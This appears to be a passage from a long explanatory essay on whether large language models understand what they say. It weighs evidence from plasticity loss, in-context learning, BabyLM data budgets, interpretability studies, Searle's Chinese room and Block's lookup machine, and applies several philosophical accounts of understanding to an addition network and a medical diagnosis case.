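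*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, a copy of the model was trained on Vietnamese, a language outside the rotation, to measure how efficiently it could learn something new.

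In the larger models, training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually, more training made it harder for every model. The decline began after roughly

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of weights)^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the number of weights therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts that it will begin after 1.8 trillion tokens, which roughly agrees with an earlier study of models that size. But the measured effects were small, and no model in the experiment had even a third of a billion weights. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all the languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of subject can't be the whole explanation.

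### Learning without changing the weights

In-context learning avoids both problems because it does not change the weights. Researchers understand some of its mechanisms. Suppose a text introduces someone called Orla Venn and later mentions "Orla" again. An attention head in an early layer has added to each token's vector a record of the token before it. At the second "Orla", a head in a later layer uses these records to locate the token that followed the first "Orla", which is "Venn", and makes "Venn" more likely to come next. Such heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) called induction heads, let a model use a name that was not in its training data.

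Attention can also do the same arithmetic as a training step. Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer 3, followed by (1, 1) with no answer. If a unit starts with weights (0, 0), one gradient step on the summed loss with a learning rate of 1 changes them to (2, 3). Its output for (1, 1) is then 5.

A simplified attention head can reach 5 with its own weights fixed. It measures how similar the question is to each example by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives 1 in both cases. It then weights the two answers by these similarities and adds them, which gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) constructed and studied attention layers that carry out gradient steps in this way. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, cites their work as a reason not to define all learning as a change of weights,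 but adds that it concerns particular models and tasks and doesn't explain in-context learning in general.

In-context learning can have large effects. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on requests that required choosing and calling the right software tool. It handled 42% of them correctly by itself and 100% when its input included a demonstration of how to handle the same request. Such a demonstration made the test easy, but the researchers read the model's reasoning in 50 cases and found it valid every time, so the model wasn't just copying the final answer.

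What a model learns from its input disappears when the software clears that input, unless an external store keeps a record. *DYNA* (2026) stores new information in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can't forget what it learned in training.

External memory has its own limits. The software has to record the right information and find it when it's needed. Facts are also easier to write down than skills. A note about a user's nut allergy can give a model the fact it needs, but notes about chess won't necessarily make it play well.

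### How much language a child hears

Children seem to need much less language than models do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, more than 20,000 times as many.

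In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. One of its main tests, BLiMP, measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. The best model that learned only to predict the next token scored 75%.

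Models of this size do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front. Someone who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to reject such mistaken rules, so they must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. On questions like these, GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance, and more data within that range didn't help.

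Other abilities need more data too. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 million words are too few for reliable in-context learning to develop. It cites Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.54% on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing would score about 50%. This was the best score at that time among models trained on up to 100 million words.

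Researchers disagree about what these results show. Wilcox and other organisers of the challenge (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's. Bazin and colleagues think the scores are too low to refute Chomsky's argument, but they don't claim the scores prove him right, since a better design might succeed without built-in grammar.

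### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison favours the models in one respect, because many of them go through their training text up to ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words may process a billion. The organisers defended this early on by arguing that people can also go back over language they remember, but Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

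In other respects, the comparison favours children. Evolution shaped their brains, whereas a language model starts with random weights. On this view, pretraining has to supply some of what children inherit as well as what they learn. Evolution can't have supplied English vocabulary, because a baby learns whichever language it hears, but it may have supplied useful expectations about how languages work. Anyone who makes this objection accepts, as Chomsky does, that the two learners start out differently, although the inherited expectations needn't be specific to language.

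Children also see, touch and act on the things people talk about. Adults point at objects and follow a child's gaze, so each word comes with information missing from a transcript. Adding images hasn't improved BabyLM models much so far, but this is only weak evidence that the other senses don't matter. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a parent holding out a cup, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image features they supplied limited the models' performance.

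Large models also learn far more than a five-year-old knows, including chemistry, law and several programming languages, so they need only part of their training text to learn grammar. This complication doesn't apply to the small models, which still have trouble with questions.

The gap in data is good evidence that language models learn differently from children, but it doesn't show that the models fail to understand what they have learned. A student who needs 500 examples to grasp a theorem may end up understanding it as well as one who needed five. Still, the need for many examples is one more reason to suspect that the models rely on the patchwork of shortcuts discussed earlier.

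### Must a system keep learning to understand?

A model with fixed weights cannot, by itself, learn anything lasting. This counts against its having understanding only if understanding requires lasting learning. If understanding requires only the ability to go on learning, and in-context learning counts, the model meets that requirement because it can learn while in use.

Cases of severe amnesia suggest that understanding doesn't require the ability to form lasting new memories. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. For the rest of his life, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, yet he could hold a conversation and do crossword puzzles, so he plainly still understood English.

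Molaison could still learn some skills. With practice, he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. The critic could therefore say that understanding requires some lasting learning, even if it isn't memory for facts. But the critic would have to explain why Molaison's grasp of a crossword clue depended on his ability to improve at mirror drawing, and it's hard to see why it would.

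The critic could also point out that Molaison had learned English in the normal way before his operation. This objection relies on a separate requirement, a suitable history, and a model's weights also result from earlier learning.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. A system that couldn't retain anything new for even a few seconds could hardly understand a conversation, because it would lose each sentence before the next one arrived. Molaison could keep track of what someone had just told him, and language models can do the same as long as the text remains in their input.

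### Using a map and making one

Whether a system can learn still affects what we can infer about it. Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the passages between them. Both use the same search procedure, so both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. They then receive reports on whether each of the 15 possible passages exists in a different network. One system builds a new map from the reports, but the other can't and keeps the old one.

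No question about the first network could have revealed this difference, because a system that applies one representation perfectly may be unable to acquire another. Wu makes this point about Othello-GPT: its internal representation of the board doesn't show that the trained network could work out the rules of a different game.

Wu separates several abilities that people often call learning. A system may follow a new rule when someone states it but be unable to find the rule from examples. Another may find the rule from well-chosen examples but be bad at choosing them. In one of Wu's cases, two learners can each ask 16 questions about combinations of features. One asks about each of the 16 combinations once and finds the rule, while the other asks about the same combination 16 times and learns almost nothing.

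The argument doesn't show that language models lack any of these abilities. Wu accepts that other evidence, such as success at learning from new examples, can show that a model has them. A system's inability to make a new map also doesn't count against its use of the old one. The system that kept its old map still finds every route correctly, by reasoning from the passages rather than looking up stored answers.

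### Which system is learning?

Wu recommends that any claim about an ability to learn should state which system has it and under what conditions. For a language model, there are at least three candidates:

| System | How it takes in something new | How it can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model with fixed weights | From its current input | The software clears the input |
| The model with an external memory | Software saves information and returns it to the input | The software fails to save it or find it again |
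| The model with its training process | Training changes the weights | Later training overwrites it |

It is true that the first system can't keep learning, if learning has to last, but the third can, although it also includes the people who choose the data and decide when to train. When someone says that a network worked out a map of Manhattan from taxi routes, the third system did this, and the released model may only be able to use the map.

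The second system is harder to judge because its memory may hold an answer that someone else supplied or one that the model worked out earlier. Other software around the model may also do part of the reasoning, which is why Wu credits success on ARC-AGI puzzles to the whole procedure that produced it. If a model works out a rule from examples, writes it down and uses the note a week later, the note only stores a rule that the model found. Deleting the note would prevent the model from using the rule next time, but that wouldn't show that the rule came from the note rather than the model.

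## What the facts decide under different accounts of understanding

What understanding requires determines whether frozen weights, next-token prediction, fixed depth or the need for so much text counts against a model. Some philosophers judge understanding by test results. Others want to know what happens inside the network, and a few think no discovery about training or performance could settle the question.

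### Understanding as an ability

On a pure ability account, the relevant facts are about which tasks a system can do. GPT-4's trouble with unusual ciphers counts against its understanding of ciphers. A theorem also counts if it limits what the system can do. The theorem about fixed depth probably does this for a model that has to follow five cups through a very long series of swaps without writing anything. A training method such as next-token prediction matters only because it gives reason to expect success on some tasks and failure on others, and test results can replace those expectations.

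Defenders of the account have to say which ability they mean. Freezing a model's weights doesn't stop it from answering questions about a subject it has learned, but it limits how the model can learn another. Wu's maps show that the first ability doesn't guarantee the second.

A pure ability account also can't distinguish between two systems that give the same answers for different reasons. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible questions, so a file listing all the answers gets every one right. Under a pure ability account, that file understands addition modulo 113. Adding a requirement to answer new questions correctly wouldn't exclude the file, because there are no new questions.

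### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn avoids this result by adding conditions about how a system gets its answers. To understand some property of a target, a system must meet four:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links connect the terms of the model to the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

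For the network that learned modular addition, the links include the token that stands for each number and the rule that takes the highest-scoring output as the answer. Such links have to be fixed before the system is used and have to run automatically. Otherwise a researcher could make almost any system look knowledgeable by finding a clever way to interpret it.

One of Freeborn's experiments shows how much depends on what counts as part of the system. He trained a small network on points in and around a doughnut-shaped surface. The target for each point was a number that is zero on the surface and nonzero everywhere else. The points where the trained network's output was zero also formed a surface with one hole, although the network was never explicitly trained on holes. Freeborn concludes that the network has some understanding of this property.

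But the network outputs only one number per point. A separate program assembled the surface and computed its number of holes. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network has captured the shape but can't derive the number of holes, so it fails the fourth condition.

Design choices also affect understanding on this account. Freeborn trained two systems on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It captured real patterns, including the loops in which Mars seems to turn back, but contained no orbit. The other had Kepler's geometry built in and only had to find the numerical values. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle, as 0.096, close to the modern value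 of 0.093. Freeborn grants the second system more understanding, though he accepts that some of the credit may belong to whoever built in Kepler's ideas.

Overall, Freeborn thinks deep networks have real but fractured understanding. An ideal scientific theory explains many phenomena with a few explicit principles, so evidence for one part of the theory supports the rest. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if its parts give one another no such support. Freeborn thinks many trained networks are partly monstrous, because what makes them succeed on one kind of input may have little to do with what makes them succeed on another.

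He gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can represent patchworks easily, gradient descent often finds them first, and once a patchwork has lowered the loss, training does little to replace it. The addition network got past this stage because its training also penalised large weights.

Freeborn's verdict is a hypothesis about a tendency, and he hasn't surveyed networks to measure how common fracture is. His four worked examples are mostly successes, so much of the evidence for fracture comes from other people's studies of shortcuts and arithmetic. He gives no verdict on large language models. He would first ask whether a model understands language, and then whether this gives it any understanding of the world. He thinks people's understanding can be fractured too, since a physicist doesn't use Newton's equations to catch a ball.

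### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three levels and connect each to something researchers can look for inside a model.

A model reaches the first level, conceptual understanding, when a single internal pattern links many appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet qualifies partly because it was strongest only when the bridge was present. If it had been as strong for other landmarks, it might have been a pattern for famous landmarks in general.

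At the second level, a model links such patterns into facts about the world, for example by connecting Michael Jordan with basketball. Some of these facts change while the model is working, such as the state of the board for Othello-GPT. The third level requires a compact mechanism that captures the principle behind many separate facts.

Next-token prediction doesn't in itself rule out any of the three levels, because researchers have found candidates for each in networks trained to predict. Someone who accepts the grounding arguments can still object at the first level that an internal pattern isn't *about* the bridge, even if it responds to the bridge reliably.

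A model may also use a high-level mechanism only some of the time. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspected that simpler rules were enough by then. So the claim that the network understands the state of the board may be true for most of a game but doubtful at the end.

### Mechanisms in control

Queloz and Beckmann deal with this problem in their later account, which applies first to individual answers. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from sound mechanisms that the case has correctly activated and that control the output. A mechanism is sound, roughly, if its internal states correspond to the relevant parts of the subject and how those parts depend on one another, and if it would produce reliable answers without interference.

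The account separates the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, which is how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does. A model with crude mechanisms that always control its behavior may get the same mixed results as one with excellent mechanisms that are often overridden. Better pretraining might help the first model, while the second may only need later training that makes better use of the mechanisms it has.

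On this account, finding a crude rule inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. For instance, Claude's rough estimate of 92 was part of a method that gave the exact sum. Finding that a good mechanism doesn't affect the model's answer doesn't show a lack of understanding either, because another good mechanism may be producing it.

Queloz and Beckmann also no longer expect understanding that shows in one way to show in others. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme when Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked it to. But when it had to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft", then correctly judged that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model did explain the rule and detect the error, so something real lay behind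 those answers even though it didn't control the writing.

The price of this precision is that the account often gives no verdict, because researchers seldom know which mechanisms controlled an answer.

### From answering to knowing

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. They set aside the question of whether these systems are conscious.

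They start from what anyone can observe, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They take these descriptions literally, then add links between mental capacities. Answering a question is evidence of knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting on a suggestion involves intention. Using these links, they argue from simple observations to a full set of mental states.

Facts about training matter little in this argument. Cappelen and Dever think that being "just a next-token predictor" doesn't show that a system can't know things, much as being "just cells" doesn't show that people can't. They don't think hallucinations and reasoning errors are decisive either, because people also make plenty of mistakes. When critics name something that models lack, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever often reply that some people also lack it, or something like it, and still have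 minds.

That reply works best against objections that cite a single missing feature. No person lacks a body, senses, lasting memory and a life among other people all at once, and the critic may think some combination of these is necessary.

The links are a more serious difficulty. They are believable because these capacities usually go together in people, but the rhyme example shows that a model can have one without another. Each link therefore needs separate evidence, which makes the inference from answering questions to having a full mental life much less secure, though such cases don't show that a model knows nothing.

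### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) would apply even to a model whose answers were perfect. He imagines himself alone in a room, receiving sheets of Chinese writing that he can't read. He follows a book of English instructions for which characters to copy out in return, and the book identifies them only by shape. People outside find his replies as good as a fluent speaker's. Searle has done everything a computer running a program would do, yet he doesn't understand the conversation. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

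According to the systems reply, the whole system, including Searle, the book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle is only one component, like a single part of a computer, so he is the wrong place to look for understanding.

Searle replies that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. So, he argues, the system wouldn't either.

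The last step is open to question, because something inside a person can do what the person can't. A person's immune system can recognise a virus the person has never heard of. Perhaps Searle's head would contain two systems, one that understands only English and one that understands only Chinese. Searle found this absurd, but his English-speaking self isn't well placed to judge, because the other system could report its opinions only in Chinese, which that self doesn't understand. This reply shows a gap in the rejoinder, but it doesn't show that the second system would understand anything.

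Better training doesn't affect the argument, because the book could contain the weights of any network. Training would change the numbers in the book, but Searle would still turn characters into numbers, then multiply and add. For a model with 8 billion weights, that takes roughly 16 billion operations per token, or about 500 years at one operation a second. He could also carry out backpropagation by hand. A camera wouldn't help, in Searle's view, because its pictures would reach him as more symbols that he couldn't interpret.

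By the same reasoning, the failures of actual models don't support Searle's argument, because the room he describes answers perfectly. Someone who cites a hallucination as evidence that he was right is making a different argument, which could fail if models became more accurate.

For Searle, whether a system understands depends on its physical make-up. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. His opponents reply that simulating a calculation does produce a real answer. They disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or a calculation in this respect, and no experiment on language models seems able to settle that.

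Freeborn's account would apply to the room as a whole, and the verdict would depend on what the book contains. If the book lists an output for every input, the system has memorised its answers and doesn't understand Chinese. If the book contains the weights of a network, whether the system understands Chinese depends on what those weights compute.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block's machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) works like that first kind of book. Programmers write and store every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but all the intelligence would belong to its programmers.

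Nobody could build a lookup table covering every sensible conversation. Even if a conversation had only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. If a model can respond sensibly to more conversations than it could store, it isn't looking up all of its replies, so it has to exploit regularities that many conversations share.

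This argument from size rules out a complete table, but the regularities a model learns may still be the wrong ones, since shortcuts such as "grass means cow" also save space. A model that computes most of its replies may also have memorised some answers, such as those to a popular test.

Block's main conclusion also holds. Good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, because it matters how a system produces its replies. His machine is an objection to pure ability accounts, not to neural networks. Unlike Searle's argument, Block's lets researchers investigate whether a system is intelligent by studying how it produces its replies.

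### Verdicts on one small network

The file of 12,769 sums is a Block machine that someone could build, so the argument from size does not help here. Freeborn trained his own version of the addition network. Its dimensions imply roughly 400,000 weights, enough to store the whole table, so he had to find out by other means whether it had done so.

Freeborn trained the network on 60% of the sums, and it grokked the task, eventually becoming nearly perfect on the rest. He also examined the score it gave each possible answer for every pair of numbers. If a score depends only on the total of the two numbers, the table of scores has a simple diagonal pattern, which a few regular waves can reproduce. Scores for separately memorised sums would need a wide mixture of waves. Freeborn found that a few waves dominated, as expected if the network was using the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues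 had found.

The table applies each account to the network before and after this change:

| Account or argument | While it fails on new sums | Once it gets them right |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ability account | No | Yes, for addition modulo 113 |
| Freeborn's four conditions | Little or none, because it mostly memorises | Yes, an especially clear case |
| Beckmann and Queloz's levels | Separate facts at most | A principle |
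| Queloz and Beckmann's sound mechanisms | No, because memorised answers control the output | Yes, with a firm hold over a tiny subject |
| Cappelen and Dever's links | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |
| Searle's argument | No | No |
| Block's objection | Applies to the stored answers | Does not apply |

Cappelen and Dever's method is hard to apply here, because a network that only outputs numbers hardly makes suggestions or holds a conversation. Accounts that require contact with the subject matter are also hard to apply, because it isn't clear what would count as contact with addition modulo 113.

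Both columns have the same loss and update rule, but their verdicts differ under four of the accounts. Under those accounts, the training method alone doesn't determine whether a network understands. The sound-mechanisms account also distinguishes a stage between the two columns. The rotation method forms gradually, so for a time the network has a good mechanism that doesn't control its answers.

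Even the favourable verdicts are narrow. As Freeborn points out, nothing suggests that the network has a general grasp of arithmetic.

### A medical diagnosis

A large language model's medical advice is much harder to judge. The possible questions for the addition network can all be listed, and each has one right answer. Nobody can list all the patients a language model might have to diagnose, and the model can use many mechanisms that differ from one case to the next.

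In the pre-eclampsia experiment described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested a suitable symptom to ask about, and its second choice, protein in the urine, was also a sign of the disease. On an ability account, one good suggestion is little evidence of understanding until the model has dealt with many other cases, including unusual ones. On the three-level account, the experiment is evidence that the model has a concept of pre-eclampsia and factual links to its symptoms. It doesn't show that the model has a principle that explains why those symptoms occur together.

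The later account is the most favourable, though only for this answer. The pattern for the disease was present and active, and suppressing it changed the suggestion, so the pattern had at least considerable control over what was suggested. But Queloz and Beckmann stress that this was one inference and that the links belong to one disease. Those links support some trust in similar cases and almost none in a case of kidney failure, for example. A general mechanism for addition supports trust more widely, because it works for sums that nobody has checked.

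Medical advice also depends more than addition does on the model's connection to its subject. The addition network receives the numbers themselves, but a language model usually receives somebody's description of a patient. If a nurse leaves out the blood pressure, the model may miss the diagnosis even if its information about the disease is complete. So a system that can request a measurement or look up the patient's records may deserve a different verdict from the model alone.

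A doctor who can't inspect a model's mechanisms can still test it by varying the case. The diagnosis should stay the same if she changes the patient's name or the order of the symptoms, and the model's confidence should usually fall if she makes the blood pressure normal. She can also ask the model about the course and treatment of the disease. But a good explanation from the model is weaker evidence of understanding than one from a colleague, because different mechanisms may have produced the diagnosis and the explanation.

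### When a failure shows missing competence

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argues that comparing people with machines requires the care that psychologists take when they compare species. It would be unfair, for example, to judge a fish's intelligence by whether it can climb a tree. Firestone, who writes mainly about recognising images, suggests giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, and adapting tasks to each. If a network has to choose from 1,000 fixed labels, people should have to choose from the same list. Otherwise, a person can say that a picture shows meaningless static, while the network has to pick one of its labels.

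Millière and Rathkopf extend this concern to language models. One form of what they call anthropocentric bias is to assume that a model's failure on a test must come from missing competence. Queloz and Beckmann's conditions suggest several other causes, and each predicts that a different kind of help will work:

| Why the model failed | What should help |
|---|---|
| It has no suitable mechanism | Further training, or an explanation of the method |
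| The mechanism stayed inactive | A different wording that activates it |
| The mechanism worked on a wrong version of the case | Correcting that version, as with the taxi model's position |
| Other mechanisms overruled it | Strengthening it or weakening the others |
| It had too little computation | Room to write out steps |

Success with such help is evidence of existing competence only if the help didn't supply the missing skill. Failure is good evidence of missing competence when it persists across fair versions of the task and no likely obstacle explains it.

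A second form of the bias is dismissing a successful method only because people don't use it. Nobody learns at school to add by rotating around several circles, but the method gives the right answer for every pair of numbers it covers.

### When a success shows competence

A correct answer is evidence of competence only if it is more likely with the competence than without it. Suppose a doctor thinks a model is equally likely to be recognising a disease from its signs or reacting to stock phrases from textbooks. If both methods would get 95% of textbook cases right, a high score on those cases doesn't change the odds. But suppose she rewrites the cases in patients' own words, and expects the first method to get 90% right and the second 30%. Each correct answer then triples the odds that the model is recognising the disease from its signs. After three correct answers on independent cases,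 those odds are 27 to 1.

The same approach applies to leaked test data. A model that has memorised the answers should do much worse on equally difficult questions written after its training text was collected, while a competent model should do about as well. A drop proves little unless the new questions are equally difficult, as the dispute over school arithmetic showed.

People are inclined to skip these checks when the text is fluent. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that used simple templates to turn users' statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Reading a mind into fluent text and anthropocentric bias both treat a model's behaviour as if it came from a person, though they seem like opposite errors. In people, a clear explanation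 is usually a sign of understanding and an absurd mistake a sign that it is missing.

### Can we do without the word?

Despite these difficulties, Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model's answer still needs to ask whether the model understands, because a purely statistical description isn't enough for that decision.

Suppose a doctor gets a surprising diagnosis from a model and wants to know whether to trust it. Knowing that the model multiplies tables of numbers and outputs probabilities doesn't help, because it does that whether it is right or wrong. Its score on a medical test doesn't settle the question either, because a model that relies on shortcuts might have the same score. To check its record on similar patients, she would have to know which patients are similar, and that depends on what disease this one has, which she doesn't yet know.

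So she has to ask how the model reached its answer. She may want to know whether it responds to the causes of the disease or only to words that often occur together, whether its answer would stay the same after irrelevant changes, and whether that answer fits with the model's answers about treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor has reintroduced the concept of understanding without using the word.

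The best reply accepts the doctor's questions but still rejects the word. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" carry expectations from human life. We expect someone who believes something to be able to check it against the world and change their mind. He argues that a bare language model computes which words are likely to come next and does neither of these things in the ordinary sense. He accepts such words as convenient shorthand, provided nobody forgets the differences. Bender goes further in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that mental vocabulary helps companies sell their products and encourages people to trust those products too much.

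A critic of this kind can talk about more than probabilities. Engineers can distinguish reliable thermometers from unreliable ones, and explain the difference, without saying that either kind understands anything. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in terms of mechanisms, correspondence with a subject, and control of the output. The doctor could use all of these terms to describe a system without saying that it understands.

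Queloz and Beckmann would answer that anything that serves the purpose of the concept of understanding is that concept, or a close descendant of it. But their version serves only part of that purpose, because on their account a model that understands how to explain something may be unable to do it. If the doctor hears that a colleague understands pre-eclampsia, she will assume that he can recognise it, explain it and treat it. She can't safely assume this about a model, even if its diagnosis came from a sound mechanism.

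Their argument does show that the doctor has to distinguish between answers that come from a grasp of how the disease works and answers that depend on a coincidence of wording. It doesn't show that she has to call the first kind understanding. If she does use the word, she needs to specify the task and the kinds of patient, because she can't assume that a model's understanding extends to others.
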